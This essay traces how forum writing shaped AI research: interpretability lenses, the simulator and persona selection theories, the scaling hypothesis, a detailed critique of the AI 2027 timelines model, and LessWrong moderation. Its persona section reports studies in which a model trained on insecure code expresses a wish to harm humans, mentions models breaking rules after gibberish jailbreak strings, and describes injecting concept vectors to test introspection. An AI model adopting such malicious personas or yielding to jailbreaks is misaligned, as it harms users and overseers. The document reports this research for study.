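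*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) measured this problem with the logit lens. A model's final vector is the middle vector plus everything that later layers add, and the logit lens treats those additions as zero. The reading will be wrong if later layers always add much the same large amount, or if they store information in different directions from earlier ones. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top guess was often the word the model had read. nostalgebraist had found that the middle layers of GPT-2 almost never look like the input, but that evidently did not hold for language models in general.

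The lens was also biased towards some tokens over others. For most layers of one GPT-Neo model, the bias was 4 to 5 bits, so the lens gave tokens about 16 to 32 times less probability than the model did, as a geometric average. The equivalent gap between the small Pythia 160M and a much larger Pythia model was 0.0068 bits.

Belrose and colleagues corrected for this with the tuned lens. For each layer they train a matrix A and a vector b, and calculate

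logits = W_U · norm(Ah + b).

The vector b makes up for what later layers add on average, and A translates from one layer's directions to those of the last layer. Training adjusts only A and b, not the model, to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's final prediction. A starts as the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and b starts at zero, so the starting formula is exactly nostalgebraist's. The tuned lens had much less bias than that formula and predicted the final output better in every family of models that Belrose and colleagues tested.

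However, a lens trained to match the final answer may show conclusions the model hasn't yet reached. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of this research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the tuned lens can hide intermediate steps for this reason. They add that neither lens shows whether the model uses the information in the reading. Later layers may ignore a vector even when a word can be recovered from it.

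In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a third version, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They call it "a principled refinement of the logit lens". They make slight changes to a middle vector, calculate how these affect the final vectors at the same position and later ones, and average the effects over a thousand prompts. This gives a matrix J and the formula logits = W_U · norm(Jh). If J is the identity matrix, this too becomes the 2020 formula. The Jacobian lens picks up words that the model might say later. When the researchers asked a Claude model to count to five, "halfway" and "done" appeared in the readings, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

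Anthropic invited an outside review of this work. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. It concludes that both lenses can find a model's intermediate concepts, but that the Jacobian lens is better at it. Most of the Jacobian lens's measured advantage came from counting words the model might output later. When the researchers restricted it to the next word, it did only slightly better than the original lens.

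The original lens is still in use. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, applied it to two of the largest open models. They inserted a vector for a concept such as bread into a model's middle layers and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Even when the model answered no, the lens often showed that the odds of "yes" were 10 to 1,000 times their normal level in the middle layers, before the last layers suppressed them. Lederman is a philosopher and Mahowald a linguist, and they describe their use of the lens as "standard methodology".

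Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) cite nostalgebraist by pseudonym in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, a study from the Chinese company Alibaba, and note that the logit lens works near a model's output but often fails in earlier layers. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) teach the method and its equations to graduate students in *Agentic Large Language Models*, and refer them to the LessWrong post in a footnote.

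### Language models as simulators of characters

In September 2022, about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, janus published an essay called "Simulators" on LessWrong. Writers on AI risk had usually pictured an advanced AI as an agent with its own goals, or else as a tool or an oracle that answers questions. janus argued that none of these pictures fits a model that has only learned to predict text. janus compared such a model to the laws of physics and the characters in the text to the objects those laws govern, calling the model a simulator and the characters simulacra.

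The distinction between a model and the characters it simulates matters because a model can continue a saint's speech or a murderer's without sharing the aims of either. According to the essay, a model that only predicts can simulate agents with any goals and make them as competent as its own abilities allow. It may therefore be a mistake to ask what the model wants, rather than what a particular character wants. "Simulators" offered arguments and examples but no decisive experiment, so readers in 2022 could do little more than judge whether the description seemed apt.

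The computer scientist Jacob Andreas made a similar case that December in an academic paper, "Language Models as Agent Models". The paper argues that because people write with beliefs and goals, a model that predicts their writing well may come to represent those of whichever author it is imitating. Andreas was more interested in how models represent authors than in janus's question of what kind of thing a model is, but a researcher who never read LessWrong could have learned much the same thing from his paper.

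The idea reached *Nature* in November 2023, when Murray Shanahan and colleagues published "Role play with large language models", which cites "Simulators". The article includes a test that readers can try with a game of twenty questions. A person playing the game thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot may say that it has thought of an object, but if the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different one that fits all its earlier replies. This suggests that it never chose an object. Shanahan's team described the model as keeping many possible characters in play and narrowing them down as a conversation goes on.

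Shanahan and Singler (2024) used the same view in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* to discuss long exchanges in which a Claude model talked about its own consciousness. They could treat the model's statements as the words of a character without having to believe them or dismiss the model as a parrot. Their first conversation opened with a prompt they had found on LessWrong.

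nostalgebraist returned to the subject in June 2025 with "the void", an essay of about 17,000 words on the character that users meet when they talk to a chatbot. Developers had asked models to play a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant at a time when no such assistant existed, so the training text contained no examples to copy. The description left most of the character blank. On nostalgebraist's account, models fill the gap partly with whatever people write about AI, including science fiction and warnings from safety researchers, so the warnings could help to produce the behaviour they describe. One reader asked what the alternative was, since never discussing the risks would probably be worse. nostalgebraist replied that people did not have to censor themselves, but should describe the AI they hoped for in as much detail as the disasters they feared.

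In February 2026, Marks, Lindsey and Olah, all at Anthropic, named the idea and stated it more fully in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their model, an LLM learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, as it learns to predict a vast collection of text. Developers then refine one of those characters, the Assistant, in post-training by rewarding some answers and discouraging others. Someone who wants to predict what a chatbot will do should therefore ask what the Assistant is like. They "claim no originality" for this and cite six earlier sources, including Andreas, janus, Shanahan's team and nostalgebraist.

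"The Persona Selection Model" mostly discusses evidence from other people's experiments. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to express a wish to harm humans in conversations that had nothing to do with code. According to the persona selection model, this happens because a programmer who quietly inserts security holes is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. If that is right, the effect should disappear when the user openly asks for insecure code, because agreeing isn't a sign of malice. Other researchers found that it does disappear.

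Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity in a model with this problem, and the same pattern appeared when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. The model behaved worse when they strengthened the pattern and better when they weakened it. Changing the supposed cause in this way gives better evidence than a resemblance between the model's answers and a villain's. The worry in "the void" also has some support. Tice and colleagues (2026) added descriptions of badly behaved AI to a model's pre-training text, and the resulting assistant behaved worse. Descriptions of good behaviour had the opposite effect.

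Marks and colleagues added their own test, a message in which a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 two tasks and tosses a coin to choose between them. In one version, heads meant working out the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to help poison a city's water. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it as the user. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The team tried 50 combinations of tasks the model liked and disliked, swapping heads and tails, and found the same preference throughout. Before post-training, the model usually gave each side about 50%.

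A pure simulator should treat the coin as fair, because the character speaking has no control over it. The result counts against the simplest reading of "Simulators", at least for post-trained models, though janus wrote mainly about models without post-training. It doesn't establish the cause, which may be that the Assistant's preferences leak into other characters, that the LLM has acquired preferences of its own, or that it has learned to tell stories that turn out as the Assistant would like.

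The theory can also account for behaviour that seems to contradict it. When a model claims that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or breaks its rules in response to a string of gibberish designed to make it do so, Marks and colleagues suggest that the LLM is trying to play the Assistant and doing it badly. This may well be true, but if the theory can attribute any odd behaviour to bad acting, the behaviour it does explain is weaker evidence for it. Most of the experiments also came before the 2026 statement of the theory, so it explains their results after the fact. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete the theory is.

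### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern published "The Scaling Hypothesis" on his site in 2020, in response to OpenAI's GPT-3. GPT-3 had much the same design as GPT-2 but was more than a hundred times larger, and it could do many tasks from a few examples in the prompt. Gwern argued that once researchers have a design that works at any size, they can train ever larger versions, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on large amounts of varied data.

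Much of this came from published laboratory work. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, had reported in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" that prediction error falls in a regular way as models grow. If N is the number of adjustable values (parameters) in a model and c is a constant, then

error = (c / N)^0.076,

as long as the model has enough data and computing power. A model ten times larger should therefore have about 16% less error. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion, so the formula predicts a fall of about 30%.

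The formula does not cover intelligence, which was the subject of Gwern's own argument. Gwern argued that a model learning to predict text picks up the easy patterns first, such as common letters, spelling and grammar. The remaining errors are then in places where a good guess takes real knowledge or reasoning, such as the last line of a proof. Each further gain is numerically small but requires more understanding. Gwern credited the hypothesis to a few pioneers of neural networks and to more recent researchers in deep learning.

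Later events have mostly supported Gwern. Companies built much larger models on broadly the same design, and these gained abilities that many researchers in 2020 had thought would require new ideas. But training methods also changed. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and outperformed a 280-billion-parameter model after training on about four times as much text. Developers have since relied more on post-training too, which Marks and colleagues say grew substantially in 2025. Gwern was right that scale would greatly advance the technology, but nobody has shown that size alone would have been enough.

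Gwern's influence is harder to establish than his foresight. He can't have inspired the scaling laws or GPT-3, because both came before the essay. People inside the laboratories also already believed in scaling. Dario Amodei, who was a research leader at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, says he made a similar argument in an internal document in 2017. The essay may have mattered more to readers outside the laboratories, who had no access to such documents. Patel, for example, has introduced Gwern as one of the first to see the scaling of LLMs coming. This is good evidence of his reputation, but it doesn't show that any company built a larger model because of him.

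### How each idea became credible

Of these ideas, the logit lens required readers to trust its author the least. Anyone who doubted it in 2020 could run the notebook, and anyone who ran it on GPT-Neo would have found that it worked badly there. A professor's name on the post would have added very little to its credibility, much as Yudkowsky argued. But the code only showed what the lens produced for a given text, and other researchers took several more years to work out what the results meant.

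"Simulators" took longer, because people first had to find the idea useful. Marks and colleagues write that it had served them well as a mental model for years. Such endorsements from specialists have some value, but Shanahan's team had read janus and the Anthropic team had read both, so their agreement may not be independent in Goldman's sense. Andreas's paper may be better evidence of independent support, since it reached a similar view by a more academic route. Wang and colleagues' experiment is better evidence still, because its result could have contradicted the idea.

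Readers of "The Scaling Hypothesis" had to wait for events to test its forecast, but even a novice can judge the result. Everyone who predicted in 2020 that scaling would work was proved right, including any who had bad reasons or simply liked the idea of large machines. One correct forecast is therefore weak evidence that a writer's next one should be believed. Judging that takes a longer record, scored against other people's. Gwern also revises his essays for years, so a reader who wants to credit him with a prediction should check that it was in the 2020 version.

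### What these histories leave out

Tracing well-known ideas back to forum posts creates survivorship bias, because bad posts don't become well known. Suppose one forum publishes 1,000 posts about language models and another publishes 30, and each produces three lasting ideas. A history of those ideas would make the two forums look equally good, although a random post on the second is about 33 times as likely to have produced one.

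Research may also take up only part of a post. People remember *interpreting GPT* for its method. The post also speculated that there might be a fundamentally better way to generate text from GPT models, but the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens do not use this idea. It reported that middle layers almost never resemble the input, a finding that did not hold for other models.

Academic databases can't easily supply the missing cases. For *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched three of them for work on mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain the internal computations of neural networks and that includes the logit lens. They note that much of the early work appeared on blogs and forums, which the databases don't list. Counts of formal publications therefore miss the forums' successes as well as their failures. They also report that academic language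 researchers complained the newcomers were "rediscovering" methods those researchers already had. An idea that looks original on LessWrong may be an old one its author hadn't come across.

A citation doesn't prove influence, because authors also cite earlier work that only resembles their own. Anthropic's researchers had worked with simulated characters before janus's essay "Simulators" appeared. In 2021 Askell and colleagues turned a plain text predictor into a rough assistant by showing it fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant behaved helpfully. The company might have gone from there to the persona selection model without reading "Simulators" or "the void". Research can also influence the posts. "the void" is partly about the assistant that came out of this early work, and nostalgebraist, who wrote it, praised Anthropic's method of training Claude's character while asking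 the company to take it further.

The mathematics gives stronger evidence that later methods descend from the logit lens. The tuned lens begins its training as the logit lens, and the Jacobian lens adds one matrix to the same formula. Still, someone else would probably have found the method before long. Researchers had trained programs to read information out of the middle layers of neural networks since at least 2016, and the logit lens needs only parts already present in the language models it is applied to. Din and colleagues also proposed a method fairly similar to the tuned lens in the same year. nostalgebraist may have brought the idea forward by a year or two, which is a real contribution in a fast-moving field, but a smaller one than the citations suggest.

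A fairer test would start with every post from a given month, before anyone knew which would succeed, and follow each of them forward.

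## A pseudonymous critic checks the AI 2027 forecast

In June 2025 titotal published a long critique of *AI 2027*, one of the most widely read forecasts about advanced AI. The forecasters replied publicly, paid titotal for finding mistakes, and kept revising their predicted dates until late 2026. Both sides published code, so readers could check much of the dispute themselves.

### How the model arrived at a date

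*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story in which AI overtakes human experts during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had previously worked at OpenAI, wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. Alexander is the blogger who decided to believe the professors about ancient history. Almost a million people visited the site in the first few weeks, and people in government later read the scenario.

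Several research supplements accompany the story. titotal examined one of them, a timelines forecast that Lifland wrote with Nikola Jurkovic. The forecast estimates when a leading AI company will have a superhuman coder, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

The simpler of the forecast's two methods starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. With the forecasters' median values, the method works like this:

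1. The best AI of early 2025 has a time horizon of 15 minutes.
2. The horizon doubles for the first time after 4.5 months.
3. An AI counts as a superhuman coder once its horizon reaches a threshold. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months and Lifland chose 10 years.
4. A few more months pass before the AI is cheap and fast enough.
5. AI speeds up AI research along the way, which brings the date forward.

A program runs the calculation many times, drawing most of the values at random from a range around each median. In about 45% of the runs growth is exponential, so each doubling takes as long as the last. In another 45% it is "superexponential", and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Growth slows in the remaining runs.

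### A curve that reaches infinity

titotal objected most strongly to the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 0.9 times as long as the last, the total time for all the doublings, however many there are, is

4.5 + 4.5(0.9) + 4.5(0.9)² + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

On the exponential curve, 45 months is enough for ten doublings, which take the horizon from 15 minutes to about 1.5 months of work. On the superexponential curve, infinitely many doublings fit into the same 45 months. The horizon after t months is

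H(t) = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^−6.58,

and at t = 45 the formula divides by zero. When titotal asked for the horizon in 2030, the answer was a complex number, a kind that can't describe a length of time.

The infinity date depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% reduction, not on the starting horizon. If the best AI of 2025 had a horizon of 15 nanoseconds, sixty billion times shorter than the real figure, the exponential curve would take about 17 years to reach Jurkovic's threshold instead of 45 months. The superexponential curve would take just under 45 months instead of 29. When a Reddit user made the same change in the forecasters' own program, the median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

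titotal granted that a formula that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation before then. The program also stops using the curve once the horizon reaches the threshold. But many curves grow faster than an exponential, so the forecasters needed a reason to choose this one, and titotal found their reasons weak. For example, AI companies used to wait longer between finishing a model and releasing it, and the forecasters thought the shrinking delay made superexponential growth more likely. titotal replied that it was evidence against it, because shrinking delays put release dates closer together than the dates on which companies finished the models, making progress look faster than it was.

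The program also held the 10% figure fixed while varying many less important numbers, even though the results depended heavily on that figure.

### The fit to past data

titotal then ran the model backwards, to see whether it gave sensible answers about years that had already happened. The test exposed a problem with step 5. The program multiplied the normal speed of research by a factor that started at about 1.1 in 2025 and, on Lifland's estimate, rose to 8.5 when a superhuman coder arrived. If s is the fraction of the way from one to the other, the factor was

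1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^s.

For dates before 2025, s is negative and the factor soon falls below 1. At s = −0.25 it is 0.66, which would mean that AI had slowed researchers by a third. With Jurkovic's values, the model implied that progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic himself estimated that AI had sped it up by only 3–30%. When titotal included the model's speedup, the superexponential curve fitted METR's past measurements badly.

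The forecasters said they preferred their other method, which starts with scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. They had fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores to estimate when AI would match the best human. titotal read the code and found that it never used this curve, but instead used a range of dates entered by each forecaster. titotal first called the write-up a falsehood, then withdrew the word after finding the dates in one of its tables, but still said most readers would think the dates came from the curve.

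A graph on the AI 2027 site had a similar problem. Its caption gave a 15% reduction per doubling where the model used 10%, and one of its data points was twice as high as it should have been. Lifland confirmed that the model had not produced the line and that it was meant only to give a rough idea. Alexander and Kokotajlo had been plotting new AI systems on versions of this graph and presenting the match as weak evidence for the forecast, but because the line was drawn by hand, a close match is very little evidence about the model.

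Finally, titotal drew six curves that each arguably fit METR's eleven data points, given a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the points. The curves reach the two thresholds at very different times, and titotal didn't endorse any of them.

| Curve | Horizon of 1.5 months | Horizon of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with Jurkovic's values | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
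| Exponential at the fast rate of 2024–2025 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gently accelerating curve | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Exponential at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off | never | never |

The choice of curve therefore decides the answer, and eleven points can't decide the choice of curve.

### The forecasters' reply

Lifland replied on LessWrong for himself and Kokotajlo, thanking titotal and promising a $500 bounty. He agreed that the graph did not represent the model, that the argument about release delays should be removed, and that the write-up should have said that even the "exponential" runs accelerate once AI starts helping with research. But he defended the conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and called the model the "least bad" one available. He also wrote that the criticisms would not significantly move the forecasters'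 median date, but later struck that out and added that they plausibly would.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* gave the revised figures in December 2025. The forecasters had corrected every problem that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found in the time-horizon method, along with a few smaller ones they had found themselves. Johnson also received $500. With Lifland's values, the corrections moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

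Nine of those 27 months came from fixing the research speedup, which turned out to be a bug. Lifland had meant to apply the growth only to the part of the factor above 1, which gives

1 + 0.1 × 75^s.

This version never falls below 1, however far back it runs. It also changes the forecast a lot. Halfway to a superhuman coder, research goes 1.87 times as fast as it would without AI, compared with 3.06 times in the faulty version. The corrected superexponential curve also fitted the past much better, though the forecasters admitted this was luck because they had not tested it before publication.

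They also replied to the point about 15 nanoseconds, writing that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, regardless of the year. That adjustment works. If the doublings below 15 minutes follow the same pattern backwards, an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds needs about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. But users of the program had to make the adjustment themselves, and the original write-up didn't explain it.

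The two sides still disagreed strongly about the superexponential curve. The forecasters said they should have given it more than 45%. They mainly argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon. If companies can build such an AI with a finite amount of computing power and better algorithms, the curve must reach infinity at some point, which an exponential never does. They added that long tasks depend on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, which carry over between tasks more easily than specialised knowledge does.

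The argument from infinite horizons is sound if its premises are true, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration begins or how strong it is. Lifland guessed that it would become substantial at horizons of weeks to months, and he conceded that the curve was probably too aggressive at shorter ones. titotal had objected that, on the median values, the horizon would grow from a thousand years of work to ten thousand in about five weeks. Computing power and data hardly change in five weeks, and the model counts the help from AI researchers separately, so it is unclear what would cause such a jump.

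In the same exchange, a LessWrong commenter who had never placed much trust in the technical model thought it amounted to a record of the forecasters' intuitions, with functions chosen to match. The commenter gave those intuitions some weight, but considered them a completely different kind of evidence from straightforwardly extrapolating existing trends. Lifland mostly agreed with the distinction, but thought METR's data provided more support than the commenter allowed.

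### Why readers believed titotal

titotal claimed to be a computational physicist with some knowledge of AI, but "certainly no expert", and left alone the parts of the forecast that called for experience inside an AI company. Nobody could verify the physics background. It hardly mattered for the main criticisms, because the doubling times add up to 45 months whoever does the sum, and the program was only about 300 lines long. The background mattered more when titotal compared the forecast with models in physics and concluded that people should not base life decisions on it. That was a judgement about standards, and a physicist has no special authority over how much evidence someone needs before changing careers.

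titotal had also corresponded with the forecasters for weeks, and Lifland had read a draft to look for factual errors. This made it unlikely that the critique simply misunderstood the code. A hostile critic who published without warning might have been equally correct, but readers would have had to wait for the reply to find out.

Most people would not check the algebra. Even the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the critique point by point in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, said he would not check the derivation of the curve. For such readers, the forecasters' admissions were better evidence than titotal's degree could have been. Goldman suggested that novices watch how experts handle each other's objections, but worried that a skilled debater might fool them. That is less likely when one side concedes errors that damage its own forecast and pays the person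 who found them.

Mowshowitz praised the substance of titotal's critique but disliked its presentation. He thought the word "bad" in the title served to lower the forecast's prestige among people who would read no further. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher whom he quoted, defended the title, arguing that many people read only titles and that the forecast had more prestige than it deserved. Mowshowitz also looked through titotal's earlier posts and noticed how many debunked claims about AI or the rationalist community. He did not go as far as alleging bias, but he could look for it only because titotal had kept the same pseudonym.

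He disagreed with titotal mainly about what to expect of a forecast. He argued that people must make decisions that depend on when advanced AI will arrive, and that a flawed estimate with published reasons helps them more than no estimate. He believed that titotal's criticisms affected the date but did not change the basic picture. This is reasonable, although the forecast had become famous largely for its date.

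### Would peer review have done better?

The economist Tyler Cowen called the critique excellent and saw it as vindicating his view that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling". Mowshowitz thought this absurd and wrote, "This is the peer! This is the review!" The forecasters had published a model, a competent stranger had criticized it in detail, and they were fixing it.

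A reader who replied to Mowshowitz thought he had missed the purpose of a journal. The reader argued that an independent editor would have asked for this kind of scrutiny before publication, and could have held the paper back until the forecasters dealt with every point. Instead, AI 2027's forecasters chose which criticisms to answer. Most people who saw the scenario would never see the critique, and might assume from the pages of supplementary research that the forecasters knew what they were doing. The reader added that a journal can review a forecast without preventing further criticism after publication.

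The faulty model was public for about two months before titotal's critique appeared, and it spread most widely during that time. The forecasters said that hundreds of people had commented on drafts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, although some saw only parts. The bug was still there after their review. A journal's two or three referees might not have found it either, since referees often don't run an author's code.

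Referees would have been more likely to catch problems of presentation. They would probably have asked for the missing uncertainty on the 10% figure and for a graph that came from the model. They might also have asked why the forecasters set the scenario in 2027 when they expected later dates. The forecasters did say in a footnote that 2027 was roughly their most likely single year and their median was somewhat later. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, one of them explained that by the time they changed their minds, it was too late to rewrite the story. They added a more prominent note to the site in November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

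Public criticism can miss errors in work that attracts little attention, and the success of this case makes that easy to overlook. titotal had meant to ignore the forecast and wait for it to fail, and read the code only because a video about it had millions of views. The same bug in a post with two hundred readers might still be there. AI 2027 also had published code, forecasters who answered their critics, and at least two critics patient enough to read the code. This case shows that a pseudonymous outsider can correct a prominent forecast, but not how often errors go unnoticed elsewhere. There is also no way to test how journal review would have handled the forecast in April 2025.

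An author can attract checkers to work that is not famous by offering an error bounty, a payment to anyone who finds a mistake. A critic needs neither a credential nor a legal name to claim it. But the author also decides what counts as a mistake, and $500 is little for a critique almost as long as the write-up it examined. titotal wrote it in spare time, apparently motivated more by annoyance at the forecast's popularity than by the money. The forecasters also offered prizes for rival scenarios, and titotal wrote one called "Slopworld", about a future of mediocre AI, but insisted it was not a forecast.

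### The forecast after the critique

The forecasters, who work together as the AI Futures Project, have since replaced the 2025 model and changed the milestone from a superhuman coder to an automated coder, which is a somewhat lower bar. An automated coder exists when the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A superhuman AI researcher is a higher bar, at which the company would rather rely entirely on AI than have the world's best human researchers without it. The dates below are not all for the same event.

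| Forecast made in | Whose forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Time-horizon method, Lifland's values | Superhuman coder | August 2027 |
| June 2025 | Lifland's revised model, two methods | Superhuman coder | 2029 and 2030 |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | even odds before 2029 |
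| November 2026 | All the forecasters | Superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 |

The new model, from December 2025, kept a superexponential curve. In its median estimate, each doubling now requires 8% less computing power and algorithmic improvement than the one before, whereas the earlier model measured doublings in months. An EA Forum member who switched the new model to exponential growth found that the automated coder did not arrive until 2042. titotal commented on the same forum that METR's plain exponential had held up for nearly a year, while the superexponential growth had not appeared.

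Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) meanwhile graded their own forecast in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress during 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo nevertheless expected the automated coder more than a year sooner than he had before.

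By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) no longer wanted to depend on time horizons, and wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew which horizon corresponded to an automated coder, and people disagreed so much about superexponential growth that their predictions differed vastly. That disagreement was central to titotal's critique fourteen months earlier.

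Their new favourite measure was uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder at about May 2028. This curve never reaches infinity, but the predicted date depends on the starting uplift. Starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered roughly the lowest plausible figure, the same calculation gives the spring of 2030. Estimates of current uplift vary widely. Anthropic's employees put theirs at 4 on average in an April survey, and people may overestimate how much a tool helps them.

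According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland had set his personal median for a superhuman coder later than the 2025 model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes, and was glad he had. He still adjusts for such mistakes, but by less, because he considers the new model better tested.

The next surprise, by contrast, was evidence of faster progress. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028. The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed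 that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

The forecasters took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the original scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that below 4%. titotal's corrections were right about the code and had made the 2025 forecast slower, but the next model's forecast now seems to have been too slow. titotal had also been confident that AI could not set off runaway progress through better software alone. A 1.7-fold speedup is far from runaway progress, but it makes that confidence harder to justify.

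Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI systems can often complete enormous software engineering projects if a computer can easily check the result and the work needs few new ideas. The post predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time on tasks of this kind that would take a person years or decades. At 90% reliability, it predicted that AI could handle only tasks that would take a person hours or days. Jurkovic's threshold of 1.5 months lies between the two, so whether AI has passed it depends on the tasks and the success rate required.

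In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) endorsed METR's findings but then rejected the November forecast. He argued that faster AI research is not evidence that AI will soon surpass experts in everything else, because progress in other fields may depend on data that is slow to collect. He also suspected that Anthropic had sped up partly by giving its researchers more computing power for experiments. The forecasters published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they asked readers for corrections.

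Readers can correct the forecasters' modelling, as titotal did, but they can't check the estimate it relies on in the same way. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Without the evidence, outsiders who suspect a different interpretation is right can't redo the analysis and must decide how far to trust METR.

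## What forum records show about sorting good posts from bad

Few forum posts attract a critic as patient as titotal, and LessWrong and the EA Forum mostly rely on filters that take less effort. On LessWrong, moderators check a newcomer's first post, readers vote on the posts that get through, and members vote again a year or more later on the posts they still value. The forums publish much of the record, so anyone can see which posts and writers do well under these filters.

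### A newcomer's first post

LessWrong's moderators read every newcomer's first submission before it appears. They used to approve almost anything earnest and reasonably well written, often adding a downvote if they thought it was bad. In spring 2023, when public interest in AI brought a rush of new members, they raised their standards. In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* (2023), a moderator advised newcomers to treat a first post as "something like an admissions-essay" and to make its main point clear in about three sentences. Posts about AI would face extra scrutiny because there were so many. The moderator recommended that anyone whose AI post fell short read for about 16 hours, think about one unanswered question for about four, and then write again.

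None of this requires a degree or a legal name, but it does require knowledge of the forum's own literature. The moderators expect members to have absorbed the principles in Yudkowsky's early posts, and the site's core readings run to more than half a million words. An amateur who has read LessWrong for years could therefore pass a test that a machine learning professor new to the site would fail.

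The moderators expected people to call this an echo chamber. They said that they try not to reject posts merely because they disagree with them, and that critics do best when they address the reasons behind a common view as well as the view itself. They also publish the posts they reject, usually with an explanation, so that others can check their decisions. *[New] Rejected Content Section* presents this public list as a compromise. Approving weak posts and leaving them to the voters wastes many people's time on each one, but if moderators reject posts in private, nobody can catch their mistakes. The standard reasons for rejection include muddled reasoning, an unclear introduction and ignorance of earlier discussion. One member who browsed the list found an article in Chinese and a long video message to Yudkowsky, and respected the moderators more afterwards.

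One moderator argued at the time that how strict they should be depends on how many submissions arrive. Suppose the moderators judge 90% of submissions correctly. In a week with 20 good submissions and 80 bad ones, they publish 18 good posts and 8 bad ones. If the number of bad submissions rises to 280, they publish 28 bad posts and the same 18 good ones. They can restore the old proportion by being stricter, but they will then reject more good posts too. The public list shows what they rejected, but readers still have to judge whether they were right.

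Members who get past this stage may still face a rate limit on their posts or comments, such as one comment a day. Moderators use it as a warning short of a ban. In an informal poll, many members said they would rather be rate-limited than lose visibility. But the same moderator admitted that some limits amounted to 80% of a ban, though they didn't feel like one to the people imposing them. Bans had come with a public explanation and an end date, and moderators had not yet explained rate limits as well as they had explained bans.

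### Epistemic status notes

Many posts begin with an epistemic status, a note in which authors state how confident they are, how much work they did or what kind of knowledge they are relying on. Gwern's essays carry such tags. *Karma Police*, an EA Forum post about the voting system, opens with "Epistemic confidence: 80%" and a hint that its author may offer bets.

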